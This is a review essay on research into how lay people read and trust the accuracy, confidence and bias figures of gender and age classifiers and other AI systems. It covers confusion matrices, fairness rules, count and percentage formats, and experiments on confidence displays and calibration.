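Participants trusted the more accurate classifier more, although the tool didn't display accuracy. They might have inferred the difference from the confidence figures or the bars, or they might have already believed that age is harder to guess than gender. One participant doubted that AI could see age at all, given how common plastic surgery is in the film industry. People who saw only the doughnut charts might have shown the same difference in trust, so the result doesn't establish that the figures caused it.

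Like the gap, the level of trust is hard to interpret. The study doesn't show how people would have rated the gender labels without the figures, so the figures may have raised trust, lowered it or had no effect. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the information lowered trust. It is also unclear whether 3.29 is too little trust for a classifier that is right 96% of the time on photographs, because "moderately confident" doesn't translate into a percentage. The participants had no decision to make, so the study didn't measure reliance.

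The three films had different confidence figures for age, but a single trust question covered all three. Asking it separately for each film would have taken little extra effort and would have shown whether a participant's trust rose and fell with the displayed confidence.

Participants rated the confidence and bias information as more useful than the charts it accompanied, although the intervals for the two ratings overlap. Ten participants found the presentation confusing or hard to read, but their specific complaints were mostly about the nested rings, the colours and what the percentages counted. Four praised the bias bars and two praised the pop-ups that explained the terms.

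People who say a figure is useful don't necessarily use it well, though. When Taka and colleagues asked what else the tool might be good for, six people suggested uses beyond film, including gender recognition on CCTV and diet plans for hospital patients. They had just looked at information about the classifiers' confidence and bias, and it evidently hadn't put them off the idea of applying such labels to real people.

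### Matching bars and the impression of accuracy

Two participants described the classifiers as accurate, which Taka and colleagues found notable because they had given participants no accuracy figures. One wrote that "the AI is very close to the ground truth" in the bottom charts and that this had raised their confidence.

The bars can't support that conclusion because they compare totals, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The participant was right about the gender classifier, at least on FairFace's photographs, but a much worse classifier could have produced equally reassuring bars.

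The same participant said that without the titles, the results could not be checked against the films. So the participant used the bars instead of checking, even though the bars describe a collection of photographs and not the film above them. Readers of demographic statistics are probably often in the same position, because they rarely have the pictures in front of them.

Taka and colleagues suggest explaining accuracy, bias and confidence better, and stating more clearly that the tool only predicts perceived gender and age. That would help, but two bars of equal height look like a good result whatever the caption says. It would be safer to replace the bars with each group's error rate, such as the number of women in every 100 whom the classifier labels as men. A small hand-labelled sample from the film itself would be better still.

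### A chatbot's guesses about its user

Other tools explain gender classifiers to the public, but without data on what people learned from them. *How Does a Computer "See" Gender?* (Baronavski and Bell) describes a Pew Research Center game in which players look for the one square of a face that changes the classifier's gender label when they cover it. *How Does the Crowd Impact the Model?* (Perikleous, Kafkalias and colleagues, 2022) presents RECANT, a tool that lets users compare the labels from several versions of a classifier, such as one trained on labels by men and another trained on labels by Black annotators. Its makers were still planning their user studies when they described it.

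More is known about people who see a machine's guesses about themselves. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues added a panel to a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMa2Chat-13B. The panel showed the chatbot's current guess at the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. Every guess started as "unknown" and changed as the conversation went on. In the full version, users could also correct a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

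Chen and colleagues inferred a user's gender from the conversation, not from a face. They appended the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and recorded the numbers inside the model at the last word. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to turn these numbers into percentages. Each category has its own yes-or-no probe, so unlike softmax scores the percentages needn't add up to 100%, and a user can in principle score low on both *male* and *female*. They had also wanted a non-binary category, but dropped it because their training conversations mixed up gender identity with sexual orientation.

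AI models wrote those training conversations by playing users of a given age or gender. On invented conversations held out from training, the probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age. With real people, the average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78% after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. One woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, and the panel then displayed her as a man with some schooling. Chen and colleagues point out that the groups are tiny, so the gap between men and women may be chance. The drop from invented to real conversations is harder to dismiss, and it shows how a developer's own test can overstate a classifier's accuracy for the people who are shown the figure.

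Nineteen people took part. Nine had doctorates, and most had a background in science or technology. Each did three tasks, asking for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with both the panel and the controls.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were correct. Chen and colleagues describe this as users calibrating their trust, though guessing someone's gender correctly is weak evidence that an exercise plan is sound. The confidence percentages seem to have mattered little, because participants knew their own age and gender and could check the labels themselves.

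The controls gave users better evidence. When one man changed his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three users found that they got longer and more detailed answers when their gender was set to male. A woman who had chosen that setting for this reason said she was sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile". Discoveries like these often lowered users' trust, justifiably, because they had found a fault in the advice itself.

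A wrong guess could also be informative. The chatbot kept recommending dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender, and the panel showed him that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. A wrong label from a classifier that only labels photographs isn't informative in this way, because there is no further behaviour for the label to explain.

Participants rated their wish to keep seeing the panel at 6.11 out of 7, although five said it was uncomfortable to see the guesses and seven worried about privacy. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also found mixed reactions when it showed people what a language model could infer from their past conversations. Most reactions were curious and average comfort was high, but most participants found at least one inference about themselves distressing.

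### A mirror that was nearly always guessing

*Biometric Mirror* (Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes a public screen that deliberately gave people poor information. It stood near a library at the University of Melbourne for 50 days, and it photographed and analysed the face of anyone who raised a hand in front of it. The screen listed the person's age and gender. After asking again for consent, it added race, emotion and ten ratings, such as attractiveness, aggressiveness and emotional stability. A column beside the results showed the algorithm's confidence in each.

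The ratings came from a model trained on 2,222 photographs of strangers' faces scored by members of the public. Wouters and colleagues knew that the model performed poorly. In their tests, 58.7% of the labels it gave were right (its precision), and it found 53.3% of the cases it should have (its recall). They describe most of its predictions as close to random.

At the end, the system picked the trait with the highest confidence value and built a story around it. Someone rated as aggressive, for example, had to imagine that the data went to the police, who would then monitor their movements. The story based a serious decision on a high confidence value from a nearly random model, to make people think about systems that really do this.

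Researchers watched for 51 hours and interviewed 40 people for about six minutes each. There were 798 interactions, and in about four out of five the person stayed to the end. Most users treated the tool as fun. They laughed at their results, photographed them and compared them with friends'.

Most interviewees didn't believe the psychological ratings, for personal reasons. A man with a low score for responsibility rejected it because he had cared for his disabled brother. People most often lost faith in the system when it got their race plainly wrong. This happened fairly often because 83% of the photographs in the underlying collection were of white people. But several people did believe the ratings. One said that the result had to be right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions". Another, labelled an introvert, wavered over whether this was true.

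None of the reactions that Wouters and colleagues report concerns the confidence column. Perhaps people ignored it, or perhaps it never came up, since the interviewers asked about accuracy and ethics in general. Either way, the numbers didn't stop some users from believing a model that was hardly better than chance. Nor did they stop a face recognition supplier and three recruitment companies from getting in touch about using or collaborating on it. (Some foreign press reports had left out that the project was a critique.)

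*Sensitive Pictures* (2022) found even more deference. Museum visitors received a postcard with a computer's reading of their emotions, based on their faces as they watched a video. Of the 32 visitors whose opinion is on record, 11 agreed with the reading, 19 partly agreed and 2 were sceptical. Some wondered whether the system had noticed feelings they had missed.

People in these studies seem to have checked the system's output against what they already knew when they could. They were quick to reject a wrong race or gender, and slower to reject a wrong emotion or personality trait, which they knew less surely. If that pattern is real, confidence scores and error rates matter most to people who cannot check the output themselves, such as readers of a statistic about films. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differ in many other ways and none was designed to test it.

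### What needs a comparison group

A study can show that a chart misleads people without a comparison group if its questions have right answers. In Taka and colleagues' study, 11 of 30 people misread "Female 27%", which is enough to conclude that the chart misleads a large share of such readers, between 22% and 53% by the study's own interval. A single clear case, such as the participant who mistook matching bars for accuracy, proves that a misreading happens but can't show how common it is. A comparison is needed only to claim that a different chart would work better.

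Trust ratings have no right answer, so they are hard to interpret without a comparison. *GLEaN* (2026) asked people to rate their trust before and after they saw evidence of an image generator's gender and skin-tone bias, either as portraits or as a table. The first rating gives a baseline, and trust fell from it by a similar amount in both groups, which suggests that the format made little difference. But both groups learned about bias, so comparing them can't rule out that people lowered their ratings partly because they sensed what the researchers expected.

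Chen and colleagues also had each participant use both interfaces, and found them significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the full panel than the plain one. They randomised the order of the tasks but apparently not of the interfaces, so practice may explain some of the difference. The full panel also included the controls, which participants liked for their own sake. No version displayed the guesses without the percentages, so the effect of the confidence figures remains unknown.

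For the film tool, the missing experiment would randomly assign people to see the charts with or without the confidence and bias figures. It would need many more than 30 people. The interval around the 3.29 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.03 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in average trust, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

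2 × (2.8 × 1.03 / difference)²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 185 people per group. With only 30 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 points or more, which is larger than the gap between trust in the gender labels and trust in the age labels. A better design would use four versions of the charts, showing both figures, only the confidence, only the bias, or neither. It could test each figure with the same total of 370 people, as long as the effect of one figure doesn't depend on whether the other is shown.

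## Tests of whether lay people understand accuracy and error figures

The questions about the film tool had right answers, but only 30 people took part. Larger studies have tested people with similar questions about error tables, fairness rules and series of visible mistakes. None used a demographic classifier, so their scores won't carry over exactly, but their questions required much of the same reasoning.

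### A table of right and wrong outputs

Specialists often summarise a two-label classifier's results in a **confusion matrix**, a table that sorts the test cases by their real category and by the label the classifier gave them. The earlier table of 1,000 film faces is one example. In the standard version, specialists use general terms instead of age groups. They call one label "positive" and the other "negative", and they call right outputs "true" and wrong ones "false".

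| Standard term | In plain words | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | Over 50, labelled "over 50" | 63 |
| False positive | 50 or under, labelled "over 50" | 27 |
| False negative | Over 50, labelled "50 or under" | 42 |
| True negative | 50 or under, labelled "50 or under" | 868 |

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested how well non-experts read confusion matrices. The figures came from COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and covered two groups of defendants.

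They began by interviewing seven people and surveying 102 online. All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. "Positive" could mean "labelled high risk" or "reoffended", and one person asked whether a true positive was a "positive positive". In the survey, 54% couldn't tell whether to read the table from label to outcome or from outcome to label, and 45% got confused by the layers of headings. For instance, when asked how many defendants were labelled high risk and reoffended, one interviewee added up everyone under "positive", which includes the false positives.

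For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues randomly gave 483 Americans one of five displays. One was the standard table and another was the same table with plain headings. The other three used the plain wording in a diagram: a tree that split the total into branches, a bar chart, or a flow chart with arrows from label to outcome. Everyone answered 11 questions and earned a bonus for correct answers. Four questions asked for a number in the display, four asked people to compare the groups or work out a percentage, and three asked what would probably happen to a new defendant. As percentages, the average scores were:

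| Display | Finding a number | Comparing | Predicting | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard table | 69% | 66% | 42% | 60% |
| Table in plain words | 90% | 72% | 58% | 74% |
| Tree | 88% | 72% | 60% | 75% |
| Bar chart | 86% | 78% | 67% | 78% |
| Flow chart | 92% | 79% | 69% | 81% |

Changing the words produced most of the improvement and also raised the average rating for ease of understanding from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7.

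The evidence for the flow chart is weaker. People answered an average of 0.73 more of the 11 questions correctly with it than with the plain table, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, and the flow chart didn't significantly outperform the bar chart. Shen and colleagues suggest that the arrows helped by showing people which way to read. That is plausible, but the arrows ran from label to outcome, and the prediction questions ran in the opposite direction. People also rated the flow chart no easier than the plain table, so a designer relying on those ratings would have missed any benefit.

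Two of the comparison questions look almost identical. One asks what percentage of the people who did not reoffend were labelled high risk, and the other asks what percentage of the people labelled high risk did not reoffend. For the film faces, the corresponding percentages are 3% (27 of 895 younger people) and 30% (27 of 90 "over 50" labels). Plain wording improved scores on the comparison questions as a group only slightly, and the gain could be chance. Shen and colleagues don't break the scores down by question, so we can't tell how many people confused the two percentages. Physicians made a mistake of this kind with mammograms, and research that von Felten and colleagues cite found it among patients too, even for familiar conditions such as strep throat and heart attacks.

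### Rules for treating groups equally

Publishing separate error rates for men and women raises the question of what equal treatment would mean. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested whether the public understands some of the usual answers. The simplest is **demographic parity**, which requires that the same share of each group gets the favourable outcome. They presented it mainly as a hiring rule under which women's share of job offers must equal their share of applicants. If 40 of 100 applicants are women, 4 of 10 offers must go to women.

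In the first survey, 147 American adults answered nine questions about the rule. In one, they read that 10 of 100 children in one group at a school got a lollipop, and had to work out how many lollipops the 200 children in the other group must get. The answer is 20. In another, they had to say whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the best-qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the best ten might all be men.

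The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Guessing would give an average of 4, because seven of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four. People who explained the rule correctly in their own words averaged 7.7, while those who explained it wrongly averaged 4.2, about the same as guessing.

Fifty-seven participants said they had relied at least partly on their own idea of fairness, and they scored more than two points lower than those who said they had used only the rule. Saha and colleagues think these participants fell back on their own ideas because they hadn't understood the rule, not because they disliked it. Lay users who read that a gender classifier is "fair to women" could easily rely on their own idea of fairness too.

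The second survey is more relevant to error rates. Saha and colleagues randomly assigned each of 349 people one of four rules. One was demographic parity, and the other three were about mistakes. The first of those three required that equal shares of unqualified men and women get offers, the second that equal shares of *qualified* men and women miss out, and the third required both. After the researchers dropped questions that didn't fit well with the rest, the average score was 53%. I estimate from the answer options that guessing would give about 40%.

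 People therefore did only a little better than chance on average.

Participants did worst on the rule about qualified people who are rejected, scoring 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity. Several couldn't see why an employer would reject qualified people. Only four of the nine questions passed the reliability check for this rule, so its score is also the least reliable. Still, the result is discouraging for demographic classifiers, because "the share of women whom the system fails to recognise as women" is also a false negative rate.

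People with a degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school, while a high school diploma alone made no difference. In both surveys, the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but in the second survey participants' confidence was unrelated to their scores.

People who understood the rules better tended to like them less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second survey, with a correlation of only 0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who grasp a rule also notice what it sacrifices. They also point to a more worrying possibility, that the people who understand bias least are the least likely to protest about it. A lack of complaints about a published error rate is therefore poor evidence that users find it acceptable.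 (Whether understanding a biased model lowers trust in it is a separate question.)

### The accuracy that people see for themselves

People who use a classifier also judge it by the mistakes they notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed 225 people 30 sentences each, written by shoppers who wanted either a jacket or a laptop. Each sentence was labeled "jacket" or "laptop", and people said whether they thought the label was correct. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy to label, but "I am going to buy a new cheap one" is impossible to label because it fits either product.

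Four of the five groups saw the same mixture of ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. Three of these groups saw eight wrong labels, an accuracy of 73%, but the mistakes were on different kinds of sentence. At the end, everyone estimated how many labels had been right.

| Wrong labels | True accuracy | Labels accepted at the time | Accuracy estimated afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
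| 8, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| 8, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| 8, on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| None, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| None, easy sentences only | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The perfect match in the second row looks like a coincidence. These people accepted 79% of the labels during the task, so they overlooked some mistakes. They then rated the labels lower afterwards, perhaps because they remembered being unsure. When eight of the ten labels on impossible sentences were wrong, people accepted 67% of those ten. Some said they had accepted the label when in doubt.

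The average estimates were all within 7 percentage points of the true 73%, but individual estimates varied much more, with standard deviations of 13 to 15 points.

The same probably applies to faces, although this experiment used text and didn't tell people that a machine had produced the labels. People will remember seeing a classifier call a bearded man a woman, but hardly anyone will notice when it puts a 52-year-old stranger in the "up to 50" group. A shop assistant could therefore think an age classifier is more accurate than it is. An assistant who rarely serves older customers also won't learn from experience how often the classifier misjudges them. Measured error rates could correct these impressions if people can understand them.

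### How many mistakes are too many

A person can understand that a classifier is right 85% of the time and still not know whether that is good enough. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, asked 50 people about imaginary systems, including an electricity monitor and two burglar alarms, and described the systems' mistakes as counts. For example, the monitor detected the clothes dryer 8 of the 10 times it ran, and twice reported the dryer when something else was running.

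The descriptions varied the system's precision (the share of its reports that are right) and its recall, or sensitivity (the share of real events that it catches). Kay and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two predicted fairly well whether people would accept a system:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

The weight α is close to 1 if people care mostly about false reports and close to 0 if they care mostly about missed events. It was about 0.36 for an alarm that sends the owner a text message and 0.53 for one that calls the police.

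Suppose one alarm catches every intruder but half of its alerts are false, while another gives no false alerts but misses half of the intruders. If the alarms send texts, the first scores 0.5^0.36 = 0.78 and the second scores 0.5^0.64 = 0.64. If they call the police instead, the second scores slightly higher, at 0.72 against 0.69, even though each alarm's sensor and error rates are the same as before.

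In a follow-up, 22 people rated both real weather forecasts that they used and imaginary ones. They found the real forecasts more acceptable than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and accuracy affected their ratings of the real forecasts less. People who say in a survey that they wouldn't accept a 15% error rate may therefore be more tolerant in practice.

These samples are small, but it is hard to dispute that no single error rate is acceptable for all uses of gender and age classifiers. A wrong guess that changes an advert matters much less than one that stops an adult from buying wine. Kay and colleagues also asked people who would both use the systems and live with the mistakes, but a shopkeeper using a demographic classifier may accept an error rate that the affected customers do not.

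### Counts or percentages

A developer could write "wrong for 16 of 180 women" or "wrong for 8.9% of women". No published test seems to have compared how well people understand these two formats for AI error rates.

The closest study is *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), which concerns an AI system's confidence in a single output. Fifty people, mostly young and well educated, judged whether each of 15 pictures of skin showed cancer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Some saw no confidence score, and some saw a percentage, such as "AI Confidence: 72". Others saw counts: in 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would really be benign. Only the people who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher.

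This result is promising, but the evidence is thin. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the analysis seems to treat their roughly 100 decisions as independent. Seeing the counts also didn't keep people from following bad advice. They switched to a wrong answer 12 times out of 21, compared with 8 out of 18 for people who saw no confidence score. Cao and colleagues asked people whether they understood the figures but didn't test their understanding.

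The comparison also changed more than the format, since the counts explain what the number refers to, unlike "AI Confidence: 72". The explanation is odd, because if the confidence is calibrated, the AI would call all 100 similar cases benign and be right about 72 of them.

The rest of the evidence comes from health communication, where the better format depends on the task. Percentages work well for a single risk. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that they were the clearest format and that "x out of 100" and "1 in x" made the same risk seem higher. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, a trial that used summaries of medical evidence, found no significant difference in comprehension between percentages and counts. But *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, concludes that "X out of 100 people like you" is consistently easier to understand.

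Part of the disagreement may be about the words around the number. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, accepts either format as long as it names the group. It accepts "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" but not "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which doesn't say whom the 10% refers to. The film tool's "Female 27%", which 11 of 30 people misread, also doesn't say what the percentage refers to.

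Counts have a clearer advantage when a person has to combine several figures, for example to work out how likely a label is to be right. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* summarises research in which **natural frequencies**, or counts of the form "a out of b", helped people with such problems. For the film faces, users would read that 105 of 1,000 faces belong to people over 50, and that the classifier labels 63 of these and 27 of the 895 younger people "over 50". They only have to add 63 and 27 to see that 63 of 90 labels are right. With percentages, they would first have to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity. Many people still get such problems wrong with counts, and von Felten and colleagues point out that counts require some mental arithmetic. They suggest words such as "rarely" instead, but those are too vague for comparing two groups. The developer could instead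 do the sum and tell users that 63 of 90 "over 50" labels are right.

The format can also change how accurate a test seems. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people saw a medical test described in natural frequencies and in odds, a less familiar format. They found the odds harder to understand but thought the test was more accurate when it was described that way. A developer could therefore make a classifier seem more accurate by describing its performance in a format that is harder to understand.

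According to *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a shared denominator helps when figures compare groups. "9 in 100 women and 4 in 100 men" is easier to compare at a glance than "wrong for 16 of 180 women and 6 of 151 men". But the rounded version doesn't show how small the test was. The gap is 4.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points either way, so there may be no real difference. It would be better to give the rates per 100 along with the number of people tested.

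### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

An error rate and the matching accuracy rate give the same information, but people may act on them differently. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from a biased AI system. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure. Emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions or pick up the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute also mention earlier experiments by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings, so the effect may depend on the task.

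Participants in the COVID-19 study preferred to read how many people would survive, but they may have understood that version less well. The study suggests a sensible compromise: state the bad outcome first, then restate it once as the good one.

### Which mistakes are likely to remain

These findings suggest describing the film classifier's errors in two short sentences with the arithmetic already done: "Of every 100 faces that this system labels 'over 50', about 30 belong to younger people. Of every 100 people over 50, it misses about 40." Nobody has tested sentences like these for a face classifier, but most people would probably read either one correctly on its own, since 90% of answers were right when Shen and colleagues asked for a number from a plainly worded table.

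Readers are still most likely to go wrong by confusing the two figures. The first is the share of people labelled "over 50" who are actually younger. The second is the share of people over 50 who don't get that label. Two of Shen and colleagues' comparison questions depended on a similar difference. Clearer wording did little to improve answers to the comparison questions as a group, and even with the best display about a fifth of the answers were wrong. For someone judging individual faces, it might be better to leave out the second figure than to explain the difference. Someone reading film statistics needs both, because the 30 wrong labels raise the reported share of older people and the 40 missed people lower it.

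## Controlled experiments on showing people the classifier's confidence

Someone can understand "95% confident" correctly and still ignore it or rely on it too much. To find out which happens, researchers have to show different people different figures and count how often they accept right and wrong outputs. Nobody seems to have done this with a gender classifier. In the closest experiments, people used an AI system's help to judge speed dates, city photographs, pictures of everyday objects, logic puzzles and clouds of moving dots.

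### Stated accuracy came first

The early large experiments tested the effect of stating a model's accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people in the United States to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about one dater's background, tastes and impressions of the other, and guessed whether that dater wanted to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some participants read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others saw no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the figure could explain a difference between the groups.

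People who were shown a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often than the rest. Those who got no figure behaved much like those who were shown 60% or 70%. These results don't fit the earlier guess that any figure reassures people, because the 60% group followed the model about as often as the group without a figure. They also don't fit the guess that any figure alarms people, because the 95% group followed the model more often than the group without a figure. The pattern fits people who expected a mediocre model and revised their opinion when they read that it was good. People may expect much more of a gender classifier than of a program that predicts romance, so the same figures could have a different effect there.

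Halfway through, everyone saw a screen showing that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. The stated accuracy mattered much less after that, explaining 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from 6.1%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got only 55% of the first 20 right, and people then treated it the same whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's early performance. People who had seen the model do well followed its later predictions more often than people who had seen it do badly, although the later predictions were identical.

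Twenty cases are a small sample to put so much weight on. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 cases right about 95% of the time. A shop assistant who goes by the first 20 customers could therefore end up with a worse idea of an age classifier's accuracy than the manual gave. (Money made no difference, incidentally: a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer didn't change how often people followed the model.)

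### Trust that follows the score

People can't tell from a model's stated accuracy which of its outputs to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether they can tell from a confidence score. Participants predicted a person's income with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. In the first of two experiments, some of the 72 participants couldn't see the model's prediction and had to decide whether to rely on it from what else they knew, including the model's confidence if it was displayed. They therefore couldn't accept a prediction simply because it looked right to them, as people can in most other experiments.

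When people could see the model's confidence scores, their trust more closely matched its reliability in each case. But seeing the scores did not make their joint decisions with the model more accurate.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an age classifier's confidence is calibrated, and is 95% for 60 of 100 customers and 60% for the other 40. A shop assistant who accepts every output will get 57 + 24 = 81 right. If she instead accepts only the 95% outputs and judges the other 40 customers herself, her trust is better calibrated, but her total depends on her own accuracy. If she is right about 60% of those 40, the total is still 81. If she is right about 75% of them, it rises to 57 + 30 = 87.

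Zhang and colleagues conclude that people need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the AI's errors. People will often struggle to do this with faces, because a photograph that is too dark or blurred for the classifier is usually hard for a person to judge too. Asking the customer for a passport avoids this problem.

### One experiment, two opposite summaries

In practice, a user may see a confidence score and an accuracy figure together. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task again to test which influences people more. They varied three things between groups: whether the model's confidence was generally high or low, what accuracy the instructions stated, and how accurate the model was on the cases people saw. After each case, people also estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model's prediction was right.

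Later researchers disagree about what the experiment showed. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) cites it as evidence that people trust predictions when confidence is high and reject them when it is low. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that confidence had "minimal impact on trust". The original results explain how both readings arose. The table gives the share of the variation between people that each figure explained, using the effect sizes in Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement.

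| Measure | Displayed confidence | Stated accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that a given prediction is right | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Final answers that agree with the model | 0.3% (could be chance) | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.5% (could be chance) | 0.8% |
| Rating of trust in the model | 0.0% (could be chance) | 3.5% |

Showing people the classifier's confidence changed what they believed about individual predictions but did not change their general trust rating. Li and Steyvers's summary fits the first row, and Nizri and colleagues' summary fits the last.

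In the middle rows, stated accuracy affected switching by the usual test and confidence didn't, but 0.8% and 0.5% are both tiny and hardly differ. They don't show that people act on accuracy and ignore confidence. The large effect on belief is also uncertain, because people saw a number between 0 and 1 shortly before they had to give one themselves, and some may just have repeated it.

The result also casts some doubt on the trust ratings in Taka and colleagues' study of the film tool. They asked people how confident they were in the age labels overall. If displayed confidence mainly changes people's beliefs about whether particular outputs are right, an overall rating could miss its effect entirely. Asking how many labels in 100 were probably wrong would have been a more sensitive measure.

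### Pictures that people could judge for themselves

The experiment with the most familiar kind of classifier found no benefit from showing confidence. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, had 74 people, mostly students, check labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The 160 pictures showed subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. Half of the labels were wrong, and half of the pictures were cropped and blurred. Everyone used four displays in random order. One had no confidence information, one gave a percentage, one coloured the label red, yellow or green, and one showed a bar chart of the five most probable labels.

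| Display | Average trust (0–100) | Labels accepted | People who liked it best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No confidence | 44.7 | 46% | 7% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46% | 26% |
| Colour | 45.6 | 45% | 17% |
| Bar chart | 45.3 | 47% | 50% |

Although 93% of people preferred to see the classifier's confidence in some form, their trust was practically the same with or without it. They spent about three seconds longer on each picture when they had a bar chart, so they didn't simply overlook it.

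Ingram and colleagues had predicted that confidence information would raise trust, and they treat the flat averages as a disappointment. But a useful display should raise trust in right labels and lower it in wrong ones, which could leave the average unchanged. The gap in trust between right and wrong labels is therefore more informative, and it was about the same with every display, for both clear and blurred pictures.

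People hardly needed the scores on the clear pictures, where they accepted 87% of the right labels and 7% of the wrong ones. They had much more room to improve on the blurred pictures, where they accepted 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones. The scores may not have helped there because people still trusted their eyes more, or because AlexNet's scores differed too little between its right and wrong labels. Nizri and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a 2022 experiment by Barbosa and colleagues on ambiguous pictures of animals, where adding probabilities didn't significantly improve the calibration of people's trust and sometimes made them more sceptical.

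Only one experiment comes close to demographic classification. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked lay people to guess ages from photographs of faces, a task on which people and models are both moderately accurate and often disagree. Seeing a model's guess made people's own guesses more accurate. Some people also saw highlights on the photograph, meant to show which areas the model had relied on. The highlights did not significantly change accuracy or trust, even when they came from a bad model or were random. Because the experiment tested explanations and not confidence scores, it does not show how displaying confidence affects understanding or trust. It does show that lay people take an age model's output into account, and that they may not notice when the information displayed beside it is worthless.

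### Scores that are too high or too low

All this assumes that the confidence score is roughly accurate, but often it isn't. Two online experiments, each with 126 people, tested the effect of inaccurate scores. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and were right about 65% of the time on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third, making it underconfident, calibrated and overconfident respectively.

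In the first experiment, participants were given no hint about whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. After ten practice photographs, they had to say which it was. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it, which is no better than guessing. People in this group then accepted too many of the AI's wrong answers, while those with the underconfident AI rejected too many right ones. In both groups, the AI's help improved people's decisions less than in the calibrated group.

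The second experiment added a message before the practice round describing the AI as overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident and explaining the term. During the round, people also learned after each photograph whether their answer was right, and at the end they learned the AI's accuracy. With these additions, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

However, their decisions did not improve. Compared with the first experiment, they accepted fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI but rejected more right ones. Within the second experiment, where people were randomly assigned to an AI, its help raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points in the calibrated group, 8.0 in the overconfident group and 7.0 in the underconfident group. People in the overconfident and underconfident groups had reasonably stopped trusting the confidence scores, but they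 had also lost trust in the answers, which were exactly as accurate as the calibrated AI's.

A human adviser who brags loses credibility in general, and people may judge an AI in the same way. The wording of the message may also have lowered trust. It explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so anyone who took the example as a description of the AI they were using would have had good reason to trust it less than it deserved.

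The message also left people to correct the scores themselves, which the designers could have done for them. In this experiment, subtracting 10 points from every score would have made the average confidence match the accuracy. Guo and colleagues' correction does much the same for real classifiers. Correcting the scores seems better than warning people that they run too high, at least when the developer has the labelled pictures needed to do it.

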